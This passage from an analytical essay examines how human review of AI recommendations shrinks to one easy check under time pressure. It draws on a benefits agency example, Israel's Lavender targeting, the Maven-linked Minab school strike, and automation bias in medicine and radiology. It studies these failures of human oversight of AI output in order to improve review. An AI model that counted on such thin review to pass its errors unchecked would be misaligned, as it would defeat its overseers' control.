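Cost depends only on total effort, so moving one minute from the unmeasured check to the measured one leaves the cost unchanged. The move changes the benefit by α₁ − α₂. If α₁ is even slightly larger than α₂, the reviewer does best by moving every minute to the measured check. Similarly, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

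At the agency, a payment to the wrong person leads to a complaint that names the reviewer, while a misread bank statement may never be discovered. Check (a) takes only ten seconds, so the reviewer soon moves on to the next file, and managers also count how many files each reviewer completes.

The model leaves out professional pride and concern for claimants, which give reviewers a reason to make checks that nobody measures. It is also theoretical, and its support in AI review is indirect. Romeo and Conti report that, in the hiring study, emphasising people's responsibility did not significantly change how much they verified, whereas telling them about possible AI errors did. The study doesn't test what happens when an auditor looks at some checks and ignores others, because reminding people of their responsibility is different from measuring their checks.

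In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied a review in which every check left a record. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The study had 66 law students review debt cases against seven legal requirements. Half of them saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the case file. The website asked for a separate decision on every part of every requirement and allowed ten minutes per case. Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the requirements than students without it, spent 12.8 fewer seconds on each, and caught most of the AI's mistakes.

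This is good evidence that people can apply several criteria to AI recommendations. It doesn't show whether the separate questions or the ten minutes made the difference, and Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the explicit checklist may have raised accuracy. Staff at the Los Angeles court that supplied the cases get about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements, and they have no standard checklist of this kind. Trained assistants took an average of 14.1 minutes to apply the study's guidelines to a case. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the requirements the researchers examined, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. The staff's shortage of time closely resembles the agency's, although they were not reviewing AI output.

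### Scoring the checks

An organisation can turn these findings into a forecast by scoring each criterion on four things. Time, visibility and auditing predict whether reviewers will keep the check, and each gets zero to two points:

- **Time:** two points if the check takes under 15 seconds, one if it takes up to a minute, and zero if it takes longer.
- **Visibility:** two points if everything the reviewer needs is already on the screen, one if it is a click away, and zero if the reviewer must search or read through a document.
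- **Auditing:** two points if someone routinely notices when a reviewer gets this check wrong, one if someone looks occasionally, and zero if nobody does.

The fourth item is the share of wrong recommendations the check exposes. It stays out of the total because it measures how useful the check is if it survives.

At the agency, the name and address appear beside the claimant's record, and mistakes lead to complaints. The citation is also on the screen, and a monthly report lists some approvals that lacked one. The text of the rule is a click away. Nobody audits the last three checks.

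| Check | Time | Visibility | Auditing | Survival score | Share of errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Name and address match | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3% |
| (b) A document is cited | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7% |
| (c) The rule applies | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| (d) The document contains what the AI reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| (e) Nothing else points the other way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

Reviewers are most likely to keep check (a), which exposes one of the 30 errors, and to drop checks (d) and (e), which together expose 21. The evidence is stronger for the time score than for the auditing score. The cut-offs and equal weights are arbitrary, and nobody has validated the score, so a one-point difference means little. A six-point gap is still a good reason to find out which checks reviewers actually do.

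The first three scores can be measured in an afternoon with a stopwatch and a reviewer's screen. The last column takes more work, because someone has to do the full check on a sample of files and record which check exposes each error. At an error rate of 5%, finding about 30 errors means checking 600 files, which would take the agency's eight reviewers three full days. Rejections from ordinary review can't be used instead, because if reviewers make only check (a), that check will appear to expose 100% of errors.

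The court study gives a real example of that column. The AI was wrong about the date of the last payment and the legal time limit in 13% of reviews, about the debtor's address in 11%, and about whether the file showed an agreement to the debt in 4%. The payment date accounted for about a quarter of its mistakes across all seven requirements, and the agreement for about 8%. A reviewer can usually check for the agreement in one place but has to search several pages for the payment date. Every case in the study had evidence of an agreement, so a reviewer who checked only that would have corrected some of the AI's false alarms but found no defective cases.

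### When one check is enough

Some psychologists would object that deciding on one cue is often a sensible use of limited time. Gigerenzer (1997), in *Bounded Rationality*, criticises theories that assume the mind has unlimited time, knowledge and computing power, and defends "fast and frugal" rules that avoid elaborate calculation. One such rule, take-the-best, chooses whichever option is better on the most important cue that separates them.

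Payne and colleagues give this view some support. They simulated ten ways of choosing between gambles and found that, under time limits, several simple rules were clearly more accurate than weighing all the information. A thorough method may be unfinished when time runs out, whereas a simple one will at least have covered the most important information. The students they tested also adapted well. The 15-second limit reduced the quality of their choices in the first half of the session, but in the second half they did about as well as they did without a limit. In *When time is money*, when delay was costly, participants who aimed for accuracy even earned less than those who aimed to save effort.

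The agency's figures support this if reviewers choose the right check. If they made only check (d), they would have time for 480 of the 600 files and would catch an average of 9.6 errors a day, slightly more than the nine they would catch by making (a), (b) and (c) on every file. One-cue rules work well when one cue is much more informative than the rest and people use that cue. Reviewers who keep the easiest check use the most informative cue only if the two happen to coincide.

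A cue can also lose its value because the AI has already used it. Suppose an earlier version of the agency's AI did not compare names and addresses. It made 58 wrong recommendations a day, of which 29 had a wrong name or address and 29 had some other fault. A reviewer who made only check (a) caught half of them. The developers then added an automatic comparison that removed 28 of the 29 mismatches. The AI now makes 30 wrong recommendations a day, and the same reviewer, working just as carefully, catches one. The AI has improved, and the reviewer's habit was good when it formed, but a match no longer helps separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

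The same full check of 600 files shows whether a cue still helps identify errors among the recommendations the AI makes. At the agency, 5% of all recommendations are wrong. Among those that pass check (a), 4.8% are wrong, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from a pass. The share falls to 3.1% among those that pass check (d). A quick check is more likely to be useful if it draws on information the AI did not have. For example, if the post room found a bag of unopened letters this morning, a reviewer could look for the claimant's name on the envelopes in seconds and might find an error that can't be detected from the file.

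## Military targeting: approving a target in seconds

The most detailed public account of a review that shrank to one check comes from the war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call into an AI system of that name. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, and had first-hand experience using AI to choose people to kill. The Israeli military disputes their account.

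### What Lavender scored and what officers checked

According to the officers, Lavender drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system learned the characteristics of known militants and searched for the same characteristics in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of incriminating characteristics, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Anyone with a high enough score became a potential target, and at its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants.

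In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to bomb someone at home had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior militant, find the address, and learn when the person was there. Intelligence staff could do this when the list contained a few dozen names. After October 7, the army decided it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever their rank, and the list grew to tens of thousands.

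About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without asking why it had marked someone or examining the raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the sources said, officers only had to check that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so the army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake.

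A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and reviewed dozens a day. Checking that the target was male was the last test of whether Lavender had marked the right person, though a strike still required an assessment of the expected civilian deaths after that.

B. also said that officers at first checked that the machine hadn't made a mistake, but came to rely on it and checked only the target's sex. This is checklist collapse, but these officers said the army had approved the shorter check, whereas managers at the benefits agency still expect reviewers to make the checks they drop.

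### Why the check could expose few errors

Checking that a target is male exposes an error only if the wrongly marked person is a woman. The sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. B. said most mistakes arose because a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. In those cases, an officer listening for a male voice would hear a man and approve the target.

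If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. Nobody has reported how many of those were women, so the table shows three possibilities, on the assumptions that everyone correctly marked was a man and that officers always identified a target's sex correctly.

| Share of wrongly marked people who were women | Errors exposed | Errors missed | Share of approved targets that were wrong |
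|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,700 | 10% |
| One in ten | 370 | 3,330 | 9.1% |
| Half | 1,850 | 1,850 | 5.3% |

The mistakes the officers described mostly involved men, so the first two rows are more plausible than the third. In those rows, an officer who confirms that the target is male learns almost nothing about whether he is a militant.

The 10% figure is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone would give it a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. A larger problem is that the army kept moving the threshold. B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower scores, and a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence staff. A sample taken at one threshold can't show how accurate the system is at a lower one. The error rate may have risen just when officers were under the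 most pressure to find targets.

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names would take about 206 hours to check, so 20 officers working eight-hour days could finish in a day and a half. At half an hour each, the names would take 18,500 hours, and the same officers would need about 116 days. These figures are only illustrative, because Abraham does not report that officers reviewed every name or how long a full check would have taken. But they show how much more time a short check saves under the capacity formula when a list grows from dozens of names to tens of thousands.

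Some of the officers defended the practice. One said that a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time but a junior militant was not, and that in war one had to accept the machine's margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that grief makes people worse at choosing targets, but that is a reason to be careful about who makes the first selection, and it doesn't justify failing to check who is using a phone now.

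The sources said officers knew that some targets would be wrong and treated the mistakes statistically. By their account, the Israeli army had an estimate of the AI's error rate and accepted it, unlike the benefits agency, whose thin review hides the error rate. Whether 20 seconds was enough then depends on whose losses the army counted. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so approving one wrong name could kill a whole household.

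### The Israeli denial and the limits of anonymous testimony

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army may attack. The IDF also said its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that they meet the definitions in international law. According to the IDF, the directives also require an individual assessment of the civilian harm expected from attacking each target.

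These directives don't contradict the officers' account, because an army's practice can fall far short of its written rules. The two sides do contradict each other about what Lavender is, and here Abraham has evidence besides the interviews. He obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. The speaker said the army had used it in May 2021 and that people make the final decisions. The lecture makes it hard to believe that the army had no such system, but it doesn't show how officers reviewed targets in late 2023.

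The testimony is worth taking seriously because the officers described work they had done themselves, and their accounts reflected badly on them. Some also defended the system, so a wish to discredit it can't explain everything they said. But six people who agreed to speak to a journalist may not be typical, and outsiders can't question them.

Some details also have more support than others. Abraham attributes the 37,000 figure to four sources and the single check to more than one source. He attributes the 20 seconds to "one source" in his introduction and later to B., who may be the same person. The evidence that the army required only one check of identity is therefore stronger than the evidence that officers generally spent 20 seconds on it.

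The Guardian's coverage isn't independent confirmation, because +972 shared its interviews with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding concerns the quality of the tools' output, not how carefully officers reviewed it.

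The testimony is good evidence that, in the first weeks of the war, some officers approved targets after a single, weak check of identity. It doesn't establish how many officers worked this way, how long the practice lasted, or how many people died because of errors that a fuller check would have caught. Investigators could learn much of this from the system's records of who approved each target, when, and which files they opened first.

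### Maven and the first day of strikes on Iran

The public record of the more recent US campaign against Iran, in 2026, contains more about speed than about what reviewers checked. The US military used the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and suggests how to carry out the attack. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

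US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which began on February 28. The figure comes from Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article summarising a Bloomberg investigation. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

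A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. That is the gap between strikes across a whole campaign, whereas B.'s 20 seconds is the time he spent on each target. If 200 reviewers had each worked for ten hours, they could have spent two hours on every target. They might also have reviewed many of the targets before the war. Without knowing how many reviewers there were or when they started, nobody outside the military can work out the coverage ratio.

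The reduction from hours to minutes is also ambiguous, because some of the time saved may previously have been spent copying coordinates between programs, which does not test whether a target is legitimate. But Bloomberg's sources say staff had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In March, a US official told reporters that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). As of October 23, the Pentagon had not published its investigation.

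The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. According to Erfan's summary, walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, which still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility when the war began. Maven then included the site among the recommended targets, according to people involved in the internal review who spoke to Bloomberg and are cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

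Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably reflected human error. By September, Bloomberg's sources were saying that some staff at US Central Command, which directs operations in the region, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some had reportedly expected the system to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

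These accounts are compatible. The database was wrong, Maven repeated the error, and people trusted the result. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. The headline of Erfan's article overstates the case, since the article describes reliance on AI as one of three failures.

At Minab, a reviewer needed to check whether the building still had a military use. Comparing recent satellite images with older ones could have tested this, but military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that comparison. Checking Maven's recommendation against the official database would have been much easier but useless, because the recommendation repeated the database's mistake. A benefits reviewer would have the same problem if the AI and the claimant's file relied on the same outdated bank balance.

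The review seems to have lacked a check for civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about their role. Erfan reports that the number of these specialists at Central Command was cut from ten to one. Managers removed this check before the strike, which is different from a hurried reviewer skipping it.

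No public account shows how long anyone spent on the Minab target or which questions they answered before approving it. There is evidence of haste, misplaced trust and a missing specialist review, but none that reviewers replaced a full set of checks with one easy one, as there is for Lavender.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the military's main databases by itself. The new warnings could catch another case like Minab, but they could also encourage staff to assume, as some already had, that Maven would warn them if anything was wrong.

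Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 raised the speed of verification and warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab case supports the warning, though speed is only part of the reason. An officer with a full day to review the target could still have approved it if the outdated record was the only evidence available. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to check newer images or consult someone who knew about the 2019 note.

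Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select targets on its own and that human commanders decide on strikes. The IDF makes a similar point about its analysts. Neither statement shows what the person looked at before deciding, and what the law requires of that person is a separate question.

### What the Somalia figures can show

An analysis of US strikes in Somalia by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and the news site The Intercept appeared in November 2026. Citing the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives Airwars' counts for the two years on either side of that date.

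| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to roughly 31 of 153, but these numbers are small enough that the difference could easily be chance.

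In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, according to The Intercept (2020). The general then in charge of US special operations in Africa told the site that the burden of proof for targeting someone "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

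Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths without AI. The looser rules arrived about nine months before Maven, so they covered all of the later period but less than half of the earlier one. Comparing this conflict with a similar one where the rules changed but Maven wasn't used might help separate the effects, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept itself concludes that it is nearly impossible to find enough cases to establish AI's role in civilian harm with certainty.

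Shabibi concludes, more cautiously, that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm. They are evidence of a faster campaign, but they don't cover how people reviewed targets, so they can't show whether any check disappeared.

A 2019 raid in Syria shows more clearly why a reviewer might need to ask who is in a detected vehicle. During the attack on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Detecting the vehicle didn't establish who was in it. The public record doesn't say what else the commander knew or checked,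 and a commander in the middle of a raid has far less time than an analyst preparing a list.

### Experiments on wrong advice about targets

Experiments can show what a reviewer would have decided without the AI, which field reports can't. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 participants in total. Participants first saw images of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. They then saw a rapid series of photographs, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian ally. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to decide whether it showed an enemy or an ally and whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their minds.

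When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in about 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. The researchers' university reported that participants' first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers about 50%. Making the robot look more human had only a modest effect.

These participants had already made their own judgment when the advice arrived, so their mistake was automation bias rather than a skipped check. Deferring was tempting because the symbols had disappeared, and participants had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the robot's advice. Following the robot would have been sensible if it had been right 90% of the time, but participants treated it as reliable without good evidence that it was. An analyst who can reopen the intelligence file is better able to question a recommendation, while an officer who checks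 only the target's sex has even less to weigh against it than these participants had.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most likely to defer to AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Respondents could change their answers after seeing a suggestion that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most.

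The pattern suggests that a short introduction to an AI tool might make reviewers trust it too much, but the survey didn't test this. It compared different people at one time, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways from those who know a little. Both studies also used members of the public or students, who had no military training, no queue of targets and no commander demanding more. The studies show that people readily give up a correct identification when a machine gives a different answer, but they didn't measure which checks trained officers would drop if they had only 20 seconds.

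## Medicine: dismissed alerts, unedited drafts and bulk claim denials

For decades, hospitals have used software that comments on doctors' decisions, and their record systems log how doctors respond, so there is far more data on human review in medicine than in warfare. The data show that doctors dismiss most drug-safety warnings, including some that matter, yet also accept many wrong suggestions from AI. Both failures may have the same cause, since the quickest response in each case is the one that gets the work done. A doctor can finish a prescription by dismissing the warning, or send a message by accepting the AI's draft.

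### What a drug-safety alert asks of a doctor

A drug-interaction alert appears when a doctor or pharmacist selects a medicine that could interact with another the patient takes. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, it interrupts the order, describes the interaction and the possible harm, and often advises the doctor to monitor the patient, change the dose or stop a drug. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than machine learning. They check a decision the doctor has already made, but the doctor still has to accept or reject their advice.

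Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and an alert warns that the combination could cause bleeding. To respond properly, the doctor would confirm that the patient still takes warfarin, look at the latest clotting test, consider a different antibiotic, and arrange an extra test if there isn't a good alternative. This might take several minutes, while overriding the alert takes a click or two, sometimes with a reason picked from a list.

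Staff override medication alerts very often. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* counted 850,672 alerts in one record system in 2023, and staff overrode 98% of them. Earlier studies of various systems found override rates between 49% and 96%.

Many overrides are correct because the doctor has information the software lacks. Nanji and colleagues (2014) reviewed overrides by American outpatient doctors and judged 53% of them appropriate on average. The share was 92% for allergy warnings but only 12% for warnings about patients with poor kidney function. These figures don't transfer directly to a system where staff override 98% of alerts, which probably produces more useless alerts. But even if 99% of the overrides in the 2023 data were right, more than 8,000 would have been wrong.

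### How acceptance falls as alerts repeat

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders and 0.0% of drug alerts.

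Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% fall in the likelihood that clinicians would accept a reminder. A clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.6 per visit. If the association is causal, adding a fourth reminder would lower acceptance to 14%, and the clinician would act on an average of 0.56 per visit, slightly fewer than before.

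Acceptance of reminders also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient that year. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors, partly because acceptance was already close to zero. Clinicians overrode 99.9% of repeated drug alerts for a patient if they had overridden the first one, compared with 58.4% if they had accepted it.

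Overriding the same drug interaction alert a second time can be sensible if the doctor considered the interaction carefully the first time. It becomes dangerous if the patient's kidneys have since begun to fail or the dose has doubled. The record of clicks doesn't show whether the doctor remembers the earlier decision or has stopped reading the alerts.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians with more patients or more visits accepted fewer alerts. This is evidence against the idea that busier clinicians dismiss more alerts, though the researchers did not measure time pressure during visits. They also tracked six new reminders to see whether clinicians accepted them less over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came in later had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Fatigue in this study therefore came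 from the number and repetition of reminders, not simply from the passage of time.

### What clinicians still look at

An alert about painkillers gives unusually clear evidence of a check that prescribers still make when the rest of their review shrinks. Some people clear certain anti-inflammatory drugs slowly because they carry variants of a gene called CYP2C9. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts that warned prescribers about these patients between 2020 and 2024.

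| Patient | Alerts accepted |
|---|---|
| Had taken this kind of drug before | 40% |
| Had not taken it before | 96% |
| Clears the drug somewhat slowly | 61% |
| Clears the drug very slowly | 70% |

Whether the patient had taken such a drug before made a difference of 56 percentage points in how often prescribers accepted the alert, while the severity of the genetic problem that triggered it made a difference of nine. Many prescribers seem to have checked mainly whether the patient had tolerated the drug before. Part of the 56-point gap may come from differences between specialties. Emergency doctors accepted 96% of the alerts and family doctors 48%, and emergency doctors probably start more new prescriptions.

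Checking whether a patient has taken a drug before is quick, but its usefulness depends on the danger the alert warns about. If a patient has taken penicillin many times without a reaction, a warning about penicillin allergy is probably false. Past use is much weaker evidence that a dose is still safe for someone whose kidneys have got worse. This difference could help explain why Nanji and colleagues found most allergy overrides appropriate and most kidney overrides inappropriate, although they didn't test this explanation.

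The reason a clinician records for overriding an alert may not show whether they thought the alert was wrong. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared. In 650 of those overrides (88%), they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement," "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". All three state what the clinician intends to do later without giving a reason to think the alert is wrong. An auditor would need to find out whether the second measurement ever took place.

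Clinicians also typed 98 comments. Some said that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, while others left the matter to another doctor or complained about the interruption. Unlike a menu choice, a comment about drug tolerance suggests that the clinician had compared the advice with what they knew of the patient.

Staff can skip the check entirely when an alert appears at the wrong time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One explained that they had opened the chart for a specific purpose, and updating the patient's resuscitation instructions wasn't a priority then. Another participant felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. Staff who don't complain about alert fatigue may therefore have given up on the alerts.

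### Cutting and ranking the alerts

If clinicians ignore alerts because most are useless, removing the useless ones should help. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic hospital whose system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant on later review. The hospital redesigned the system and cut alerts by 75%, and acceptance improved.

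However, a higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that anyone is reading alerts more carefully. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Suppose the pharmacists had received 100 alerts and overridden 93. If the hospital had removed 50 that they always overrode, they would have overridden 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without changing their behaviour. This would have saved them time, but to show that review had improved, the hospital would need to find that they caught more of the dangerous prescriptions.

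A hospital can also rank alerts by how hard they are to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often alerts at three levels stopped a prescription.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 97% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1% |

The mandatory alerts may have worked partly because they left prescribers little choice, so the 97% rate is weak evidence of careful reading. The warnings are more encouraging because they stopped 37,039 prescriptions, over ten times as many as the mandatory alerts, and the 54% rate suggests that people weren't dismissing them by reflex. But ranking alerts lets errors at the lowest level through. This hospital had downgraded alerts about drugs prescribed for the wrong condition, and prescribers then issued more of those prescriptions.

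Records of earlier doses offer a more selective way to cut alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* used these records to find allergy warnings about drugs that patients had already received. A system could check the records itself and show the doctor only the warnings they don't resolve.

### Radiologists and wrong AI scores

When AI offers a diagnosis rather than an alert, doctors tend to err towards accepting it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a score that the researchers attributed to an AI system. The first ten scores were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

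| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the score was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. But everyone saw a score beside every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have erred without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) also notes that the AI was simulated and that a system wrong in 12 of 40 cases is not typical of practice.

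In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader found 71% of those cancers (about ten) alone and 39% (between five and six) with the AI.

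Readers also looked around slightly less in those cases, with 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second instead of 0.47. Cases in which the AI marked nothing took about 25 seconds to read, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, so the difference is less than one fixation per case. That seems too small to explain the missed cancers alone, unless the missing fixation was usually the important one. Readers may have looked at the right area and taken the absence of a mark as a reason not to worry, which would be automation bias rather than checklist collapse.

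Readers cleared more healthy breasts with the AI than without it, even when the AI had wrongly marked them. Across 14 such cases, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. One case had AI scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it on their own, but only two did so with the AI, so the low scores may have reassured them. Readers seem to have taken both low scores and absent marks as signs that nothing was wrong, whether or not that was true.

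The study was small, used one company's software, and contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see. Hall (2026) points out in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience with AI. The study also doesn't show that AI makes screening worse overall. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane discusses it alongside another study from the same month, in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists.

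AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment, also led by Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's scores by one category. Radiologists followed the altered score in 36% of cases when they saw it before making their own reading, and in 34% when they saw it afterwards. Both rates fell to about 17% when heatmaps were added, whereas the heatmaps in the 2023 study encouraged over-diagnosis. The radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same images, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

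### When specialists resist the AI

Some specialists resist wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as normal without false AI marks, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help. They adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in 12 of them, or 0.2%. This rate is low mostly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. The rate among those 120 assessments was 10%, which is a better measure of how well the pathologists caught the AI's errors.

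In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample, saw the AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one 38 times, about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgment 29 times. Under time pressure, the 7% rate stayed about the same, but the resulting errors were larger. Hurried reviewers may therefore do more damage when they defer to AI, even if they don't defer more often. The study did not test these comparisons statistically because the sample had become too small.

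### Drafted messages and suggested diagnoses

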